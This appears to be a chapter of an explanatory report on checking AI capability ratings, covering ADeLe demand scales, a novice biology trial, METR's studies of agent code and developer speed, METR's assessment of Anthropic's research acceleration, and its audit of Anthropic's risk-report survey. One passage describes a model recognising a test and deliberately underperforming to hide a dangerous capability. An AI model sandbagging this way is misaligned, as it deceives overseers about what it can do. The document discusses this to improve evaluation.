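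### From a demand profile to a chance of success

If the scales measure what their names suggest, comparing a model's abilities with a new question's demands should give a reasonable prediction. The supplement includes a simple formula for this:

S = [(Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)ʳ + gʳ)/19]^(1/r), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

S is the predicted chance of success, aᵢ is the model's ability on rubric i, dᵢ is the question's demand on that rubric, and g is the chance of guessing correctly. For each rubric, σ turns the gap between ability and demand into a probability. The formula then takes a kind of average of the 18 probabilities and g. A lower r gives the smallest values more influence. Of the three settings the researchers compared, r = 0.25 ranked questions best.

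One of ADeLe's questions, about a 58-year-old man, demands level 5 knowledge of applied sciences and professions, level 4 knowledge of the natural sciences, and lower levels on every other rubric. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every rubric and a 25% chance of guessing the answer.

| Demand level | Number of rubrics | Ability minus demand | Probability from each rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
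| 0 | 5 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 27% |

Raising each probability to the power of 0.25, summing the results and g^0.25, and dividing by 19 gives about 0.937. Raising that to the fourth power gives a predicted chance of success of about 77%.

This seems too high for a model that falls short of the most important demand. If its knowledge of applied sciences dropped from 4 to 1, the prediction would fall only to about 71%, because 17 other rubrics would still raise the average. But a person who knows no medicine can't make up for it by reading carefully. The formula also works poorly for open questions, where guessing is impossible and g is zero. Even a model with unlimited abilities would then get a prediction of only 81%.

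The formula is still fairly good at ranking questions. Its average AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, is 0.757. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. But its calibration error, the average gap between predicted chances and actual success rates, is about 11 percentage points.

### How well did the levels predict new results?

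The paper's main predictions come from a random forest, which combines many decision trees that each split questions by their demands. The researchers trained one for each of 15 models on that model's earlier successes and failures. They compared these forests with predictors based on other descriptions of the questions. One used Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, and another used Miller and Tang's list of six common chatbot uses. A third used only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The table gives the average AUROC, with more weight given to more accurate models.

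| Questions to predict | ADeLe | Bloom | Miller and Tang | Difficulty from 1 to 5 | Best combination of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.838 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.811 | 0.618 | 0.594 | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.582 | 0.558 | 0.699 | 0.711 |

(The captions of two tables in the supplement swap "task" and "benchmark", but its other tables make clear which figures belong to which.)

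ADeLe did best in every row, and its predicted chances were realistic, with a calibration error of 2.4 percentage points on unseen tasks and 3.8 on unseen benchmarks. But its lead over the best combination shrank from 0.073 on familiar tasks to 0.036 on unseen benchmarks. A general scale would be most useful on new benchmarks, where asking GPT-4o for one difficulty rating worked nearly as well.

For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the advantage may be smaller still. In the supplement, several variants of the ADeLe predictor that use at least six dimensions have AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.74 for o1 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.67 for the single difficulty rating.

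Microsoft's post about the research, *ADeLe*, says the predictions are about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B and work on unfamiliar tasks. The figure seems to be the AUROC, which the ADeLe Team reports as 0.882 and 0.870 for these models on familiar tasks, and 0.851 and 0.843 on unseen ones. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are right. GPT-4o answered 71% of ADeLe's questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time.

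Good predictions also don't show that each rubric measures the ability it names. A predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, with no information about reasoning or knowledge, had an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks. According to the supplement, these features explain much of models' success on current benchmarks, and test designers should control for them. A benchmark score may therefore partly reflect how unusual or long its questions are.

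Using fewer rubrics hardly affects the results either. With six dimensions, including unguessability, the AUROC on unseen benchmarks was 0.742, and with eleven broader ones it was 0.745, compared with 0.747 for the full set. The predictions are therefore good evidence that demand ratings contain useful information, but weak evidence that AI models have 18 distinct abilities. The ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of taxonomy is "not that relevant" if researchers then test how well it predicts. Bloom's taxonomy predicted much worse, so the choice matters somewhat, but several reasonable sets of rubrics might predict about equally well.

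ADeLe still has an advantage over the OECD indicators, where experts assign levels to AI systems directly. If GPT-4o misjudges what questions demand, ADeLe's predictions get worse and researchers can notice. The OECD has no comparable check on whether a level 3 rating leads to the right expectations of a system.

The results are also old for this field, as they first appeared in March 2025. The 15 models tested include GPT-3.5 and several small models, and the newest are o1 and the first models based on DeepSeek's R1. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. Because o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, newer models may fail too few to show where their abilities end. The supplement suggests adding levels above 5, which would require harder questions and new descriptions.

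ADeLe's first version also consists of text questions with short answers or proofs, whereas many current ratings cover projects on which an agent uses tools for hours. If Heron had an ADeLe rating of 5 for logical reasoning, the company would still need to test whether that rating predicts how many software faults Heron repairs.

### Weak effort and recognised tests

All these checks assume that the model used its full capability under conditions that let it succeed. Weak elicitation breaks that assumption. If testers give Heron a poor editor or too little time, its score will partly measure their setup, a form of what Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty.

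Weak elicitation can make a scale look more valid. Suppose a time limit stops every model from finishing the longest tasks. Success rates will fall steadily as tasks get longer, and two tests with the same limit will give similar results. Both may also predict results on a third test with that limit. But these results don't show what the models could do with more time. The company can find out by raising the limit on a sample of tasks until scores stop rising, and by trying several prompts and sets of tools.

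A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might work more carefully than usual, refuse requests it would otherwise accept, or deliberately underperform. An inflated score would make users too confident in the model's everyday work, and a deflated one could hide a dangerous capability.

One check gives the model the same kind of task in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like ordinary work. Suppose Heron repairs 82 of 100 faults in the exam form and 70 of 100 comparable faults in the work form. The difference is 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 24, so the company would need to test more faults to be confident that the gap is real. It would also have to rule out mundane explanations, such as clearer instructions in the exam form.

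Matching scores could mean that Heron behaves consistently or that it recognised both forms as tests. The company can make the second form more realistic by using faults from its own recent work and giving Heron the original reports and the usual tools. As the tasks become more like real work, the company has less control over their difficulty, which makes it harder to compare Heron with earlier models.

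## Comparing ratings with what happens in real use

ADeLe's demand levels predicted how models would do on new questions, but those questions were still part of a test. To see what happens to Heron's repairs in everyday work, the company needs an outside criterion, which is a measure of the result people care about that is independent of the rating and its tests. This could be the share of repairs that are still in use three months later and haven't caused a new fault.

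If the criterion depends on the rating, the comparison is circular. Suppose engineers approve Heron's repairs after only a quick look because they know it is at level 4. The rating will then raise Heron's approval rate, which will seem to confirm the rating. The company can prevent this by hiding the model's name and level from the engineers, or by counting customer complaints instead of approvals.

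An independent criterion can still be unreliable, which makes a good rating look worse than it is. In classical test theory,

r_observed = r_true × √(r_rating × r_criterion)

where r_true is the correlation between the rating and the criterion if both were free of random error, and the two terms under the root are their reliabilities. If r_true is 0.80, the rating's reliability 0.80 and the criterion's 0.50, the company will observe a correlation of only about 0.51.

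The company may also have too few cases to compare. If it uses only models that reached level 4, it won't find out how well a level 3 model would have done. Repairs by level 3 models might last just as long, and the company wouldn't know that its cut-off serves no purpose. It could check by giving a level 3 model a random sample of low-risk faults to repair.

### Biology: a trial with novices

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to some models because they couldn't rule out that the models would give novices dangerous help with biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone, and recorded who completed a set of laboratory tasks. This measure is independent of the ratings because it depends on what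 people achieved in a laboratory, not on the models' scores on written tests.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the whole set, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the trial's results are compatible with very different effects. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. As a ratio, AI could have cut the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripled it. If AI had truly doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had about a one in four chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to four in five would take roughly 320 people in each group.

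The main outcome was also so difficult that almost everyone failed, which can hide partial progress. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

The trial counts against some strong claims. The upper end of the 95% interval for the AI group's success rate is about 13%, so a developer's claim that these models let most novices do the work would have been wrong, at least for people like the participants and in the time they had. But a trial could overturn the precautionary ratings only if it ruled out any increase large enough to be dangerous, and this one is consistent with a near tripling. Even a small increase could matter if many people tried.

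The results are even weaker evidence about models released in 2026. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since found that Claude Opus 5.5 reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A newer model may explain a failed step better or be usable by people with less skill. Trials with people take months to run and analyse, so developers may have replaced the models by the time the results come out.

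### Software: passing tests and getting accepted

Programming ratings often rest on automated tests, which can check that a payment goes through but not whether the next programmer will understand the code. These ratings can be compared with whether a project's maintainers, who look after the software and decide which changes go into it, would accept the code. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review.

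METR followed this up in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the PRs that passed the benchmark's tests.

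Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They approved about two thirds of these. METR adjusts for this by dividing the agent's approval rate by the approval rate for human-written changes. For example, if maintainers approve 34% of an agent's passing changes and 68% of the human-written ones, the agent's adjusted approval rate is 34/68, or 50%.

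If maintainers would reject half of Heron's passing repairs too, only 41 of its 82 successes would be usable without changes. However, the agents in METR's study had no chance to revise their work, whereas human programmers usually can after getting comments. The comparison is therefore most relevant to a company that wants to use a model's code unchanged. A company whose engineers send comments back to Heron would need to measure how many repairs they accept after one or two rounds, and how long that takes them.

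### Software: believed and measured speed

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are another kind of rating. In 2025, METR compared such estimates with recorded working times. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most developers chose Cursor Pro, a programming tool, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

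The developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut them by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what the developers believed.

A follow-up study by METR (2026) found different results with newer tools. Among the original developers who took part again, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

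METR believes that AI tools from late 2025 probably sped up these developers, and that the true gain could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from the trial. Suppose AI saves a developer 40% of the time on half of her tasks and nothing on the rest. If she withholds the tasks where AI helps because she might have to do them without it, the trial will show no saving, even though her average saving is 20%. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

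The two studies show that skilled people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, but the results don't support a fixed correction, such as subtracting 39 points from whatever developers report. A company that rates how much work AI has taken over by asking its staff should therefore also time a random sample of their tasks.

### Research: finished engineering and rejected results

Ratings of research ability can be checked against the judgement of people who know the research question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome, so the problem was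 probably not specific to Claude.

Both projects would count as successes in a rating of engineering alone, but as failures in a rating of research ability. The difference also matters for Epoch AI's automation scale, because an agent can do most of the labour on a project whose result nobody wants to use.

Two projects are very little evidence about how often agents fail at research. An agent that succeeds on up to 78% of such projects would still fail twice in a row at least 5% of the time. The original authors were also not neutral judges, since they had their own answers in mind and may have expected similar ones. Having them also judge results from human newcomers, without knowing who produced which, would show whether they are equally hard on people.

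Two months later, OpenAI claimed to have reached an "automated research intern". This doesn't contradict the study, because OpenAI's claim covers only well-defined tasks, while the agents in the study had to handle open-ended questions.

### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

Anthropic's automation index rates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. If Claude is taking over more of the work, better models should arrive sooner, unless something else holds the research back. The pace of progress could therefore be used to check the index. METR published an assessment of that pace on 5 November 2026.

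METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. They saw data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, as well as benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic declined a small number of requests. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

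METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

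METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 also leaves out some of the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. This is a practical example of the objection that the index has no natural unit.

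When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Suppose its scores rose by 10 points a year in that period and by 19 points a year since. If a normal pace is 13 points a year, the recent pace is only about 1.5 times normal.

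The AECI is also limited because it is built from benchmarks and doesn't measure real use. It is independent of the automation index, since it doesn't need a judge model to decide who led the work. But METR acknowledges that well-specified tasks may overstate the wider improvement. Progress on questions with checkable answers could double in speed while progress in choosing which experiment to run speeds up less.

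### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

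In informal Slack polls in October, the company's staff estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates have risen quickly. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a median estimate of 2 times from Anthropic researchers for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and an average of 4 times for Mythos. METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

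Even if the figure of 12 were right, it could be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. Suppose half the time needed to build a better model goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for training runs, which AI doesn't speed up. The whole process then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the earlier time, so the overall pace rises by a factor of about 1.8.

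Counts of code raise the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, asks what that implies for a researcher's total output. If coding took half of a researcher's time and each project still needs the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the number of finished projects. An eightfold rise in code would then have to include a lot of code that people wouldn't have bothered to write before, or that adds little.

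Outsiders can't properly check METR's 80% figure. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR writes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

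That reason is plausible, but readers get only the benchmark trend and a few remarks from interviews, and have to trust METR on the rest. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic of rapid self-improvement thought the report left out too much, and that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also wants far more concrete evidence.

### Can three different findings all be true?

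In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. Six weeks later, METR estimated the pace at around double. The automation index had risen steeply since February, but the three findings concern different quantities.

| Source | Quantity | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation index | Share of a fixed set of research work that Claude leads | February to August 2026 | Under 1% to 26% |
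| Opus 5.5 system card | Acceleration caused by AI | Up to September 2026 | No sustained doubling |
| METR | Acceleration from all causes on well-specified tasks | October 2025 to October 2026, against March 2024 to October 2025 | Around 2 times |

The system card counts only the part of the acceleration that AI caused. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. For AI alone to double the pace at that share, the total would have to be 2.25 times the old rate, which is inside METR's interval. METR's figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding, but they don't confirm it.

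The Opus 5.5 card and METR's data also cover different periods. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), recalls that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR had data up to late October, including a model that finished training after the card came out. A few strong models may also be too short a run to call "sustained", though METR thought the newest ones made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

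The automation index and the pace can change independently, so even a large rise in the index may not come with a matching change in pace. METR measured the acceleration from October 2025, but by Anthropic's ratings Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. The earliest part of the acceleration therefore can't have come from work that Claude led. It could have come from hiring and other human factors, or from work that Claude assisted with but didn't lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that assistance still accounts for most of AI's contribution.

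METR's report is thus weak support for the index, because many other things at Anthropic went up in 2026 along with the index and the pace. A better test would compare teams. If the index measures something that matters for progress, teams where Claude took over more of the work should have sped up more, after adjusting for how easy each kind of research is to automate and measure.

The differences in wording matter because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to the pace of progress. According to the summary of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to compute or other inputs. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment or see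 the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" it.

Whether Cotra is right depends partly on what "attributable" means. METR's estimates put Anthropic at about the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling, and slightly below it if AI's own contribution has to double the pace. The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared the present with an average period that may have been slow, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate.

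According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

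The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "not yet" was a firmer answer than the evidence allowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace, including where the company stands relative to its policy. To settle the disagreement with Cotra, that analysis would need to state the baseline rate and the latest model it covers, and give the estimate both with and without the part that Anthropic doesn't attribute to AI.

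## Auditing a rating from outside

When Anthropic publishes its own analysis of the pace of progress, someone outside the company will need to check it. METR has already checked an earlier Anthropic claim about automated research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (8 May 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the company's evidence didn't establish it.

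### The claim about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that AI models automate research and development and rapidly speed up a technical field. This could upset the balance of power between countries or, if the models had dangerous goals of their own, lead to catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

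Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level (L4) researcher at the company, and so couldn't fully automate AI research. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that a model would automate AI research before fields such as weapons research. It concluded that the risk was very low in every field.

A developer would normally support the first step with test results, but Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show what it couldn't do. SmarterX, a marketing blog, gives the example of a test of optimising kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. Opus 4.6 reached a speed-up of 427 times, well above the threshold of 300 that represented 40 hours of human work. Because the tests could no longer rule out the level, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

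### What METR saw and concluded

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of how it followed up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster progress. It also sent examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes. METR already had material from an earlier review: the answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the public report leaves out.

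METR graded each fault it found. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim but leaves the main conclusion standing, and a critical issue is severe enough that it probably affects that conclusion. METR found no critical issues. Its verdicts on the three central claims were:

| Claim | Reasoning behind it | METR's view of the claim |
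|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR therefore accepted the premise and the conclusion but doubted that one followed from the other. AI systems could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Progress could then speed up enormously without full automation, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled by October with people still supervising the work, which supports this objection.

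METR also wanted an explicit argument for using AI research as a proxy. It thought the assumption was probably correct, but Anthropic hadn't compared how soon models might automate different fields.

If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. Someone advising a developer before a release, or about a model that only the developer's staff can use, wouldn't have the evidence from public use. If that person had only the survey, they should conclude that the developer hasn't ruled the level out.

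The review also took time. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published more than three weeks later. By then AISI had tested the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover.

### The survey of 16 staff

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that runs the model as an agent). Eleven participants chose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted the other five, who had chosen higher answers, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

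| Fault | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work, and how much better tools could draw out of a model | Significant |
| Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with the people who gave higher answers | Minor |
| The title and wording pointed towards ruling the level out | Minor |
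| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| The report left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements | Minor |

The lowest answer is a serious problem because people with very different beliefs had to choose it. If all 16 respondents thought Opus 4.6 had a 40% chance of replacing a researcher, the result would look the same as if they all thought the chance was 1%, but only the 1% estimate would support a rating of "very low".

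The one-sided follow-up could change the count in only one direction. Suppose that in a similar survey five people answer "likely" and eleven answer "unlikely", and two people in each group misread the question. The mistakes cancel, so the first count of five is correct. If the company re-asks only the five, it finds two mistakes and lowers the count to three. If it also re-asks the other eleven, it finds the two opposite mistakes and the count returns to five.

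Nobody checked whether the eleven participants in Anthropic's survey had understood the question. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly giving the low answer, there was a 69% chance (1 − 0.9¹¹) that at least one did. If even one did, the claim that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold would be false.

METR rated this fault as minor because it saw no reason, in the summaries it received, to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. That rating is reasonable if the fault is judged by its effect on the report's conclusion, which METR supported with other evidence. But the follow-up changed the survey's result more than anything else did. Before the follow-up, 5 of 16 people (31%) had given an answer higher than the lowest one.

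One of those five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if that is true, we still don't know what the person thought about the right question. METR proposed reporting that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one had not directly answered.

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level Anthropic wanted to rule in or out. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR accepted that a survey may mention its purpose, but thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do.

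A better question would have helped more than a larger survey. If the 16 had been a random sample of staff, getting no positive answers would be consistent with up to about 17% of all staff believing the model met the threshold. With no positive answers from 160 participants, that limit would fall to about 2%, but the researchers still wouldn't know whether those who answered no thought there was a 1% or a 45% chance that the model met the threshold.

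Adding participants also wouldn't help if staff are poor judges of the matter. METR's doubts come partly from its trial in which developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR was especially sceptical of guesses about how much better tools could improve a model that people had barely used. According to SmarterX, the same 16 people reported productivity gains ranging from 30% to 700%. They may have done very different work, but they may also have had no common way of estimating the gain.

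METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more participants, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model and with what access. Beyond surveys, it suggested that Anthropic track measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on inputs to AI research.

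METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the report as Anthropic first published it. The updated version drops two faults because it assumes that Anthropic will disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest". METR said it expected these changes to the public report and would publish another review if the actual changes affected its opinions. The edits would make the description of the survey more accurate but wouldn't make the survey better evidence, and four significant issues remain in the updated review.

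### A procedure for other ratings

An auditor can check other ratings in much the same way. The table lists what to request at each step and what result should change the rating.

| Step | Record to request | Finding that should change the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the exact claim | Every published wording, the level description, the date and the model version | The evidence supports only a weaker claim |
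| Obtain the instrument and raw ratings | The questions or tasks as raters saw them, all first answers and every later change | Missing or altered answers moved the result across the cut-off |
| Re-rate a blind sample | Full test records, without model names or the original ratings | The corrected result falls on the other side of the cut-off |
| Test the cut-off | Dated notes on who chose it and why | The developer moved it after seeing the results, or the harm could occur below it |
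| Recompute the headline | The scoring rules, the calculations and a list of excluded cases | An equally defensible rule gives a different level |
| Seek evidence the developer didn't choose | Access for the auditor's own tests, and reports from users | The model does much better or worse than its level implies |
| Publish the terms of access | The contract, refused requests and redactions (passages removed before publication) | The missing evidence could reverse the result |

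The first step matters because developers often word a claim in several ways. In the summary of its February report, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. In the passage METR quoted and assessed, Anthropic said the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point. A model could be fairly close to full automation and still satisfy the second wording, so METR's agreement with that wording doesn't imply agreement with the first.

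To see how the middle steps work, suppose Heron's owner tests it on 100 faults that fit the rewritten description of level 4. The company counts 84 repairs, above its cut-off of 80. An auditor randomly picks half of the repairs (42) and half of the failures (8) for blind re-rating. The new raters reject 4 of the 42 repairs and accept 1 of the 8 failures. Scaled up to the full test, that would remove about 8 repairs and add about 2, leaving about 78, which is below the cut-off.

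Heron would then miss level 4. The estimate would have been 76 if the auditor had re-rated only the repairs, and 86 if the auditor had re-rated only the failures. The sample has to include both repairs and failures for the same reason that Anthropic should have followed up with people on both sides. Because the estimate of 78 is so close to the cut-off, the auditor should re-rate the other 50 cases before recommending a lower level.

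The logs might also show that Heron attempted to repair 106 faults, and that the company dropped six because it considered them badly written. If Heron failed all six and they were sound, its score is 84 out of 106, or 79%. The auditor needs to read those six faults and check whether the company also looked for badly written faults among those Heron repaired.

Next, the auditor could give Heron 50 new faults of the same kind from a source the company had no part in choosing. If Heron repaired 25 of them, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 36% to 64%. This would be strong evidence against level 4, provided the new faults were no harder than the level describes.

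An audit may also find that the evidence for a rating is too weak without finding that the rating is wrong. The right response depends on what people use the rating for. If Heron's owner uses level 4 to persuade customers to accept repairs without reading them, the owner should withdraw that claim until it has better evidence. But if a developer uses a low rating to justify weaker safeguards, it should switch to a precautionary rating. METR didn't ask for this for Opus 4.6, because it had other evidence that the risk was very low.

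For the last step, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a useful example. METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated at the top that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check the removed text, but they learn whether the auditor thinks it matters.

### Who controls what the auditor publishes

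METR reviewed the February report under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose whether it had. Anthropic redacted nothing. It also had a general right to veto publication, which METR attributes to the review process still being a pilot. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact information but not veto publication.

A veto over publication can mislead the public even if every published review is accurate. Suppose auditors complete ten reviews and reject the developer's conclusion in four. If developers block three of those four, the public sees seven reviews, only one of them negative. The rejection rate looks like 14% when it is 40%.

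This is less worrying in METR's case because Anthropic let METR tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have asked questions if the review had never appeared. Anthropic also allowed a review in which METR called the company's evidence inadequate. But the review supported Anthropic's conclusion, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with a review that rejected that conclusion.

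Money is another possible source of influence. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it is unlikely to need a developer's fees to survive. But it can't do this work without access, and a developer can decline to invite it back.

The developer usually chooses its auditor too. A separate body could commission the review instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, even when both work for the same company.

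### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. By late November, both companies had started doing so, on different terms.

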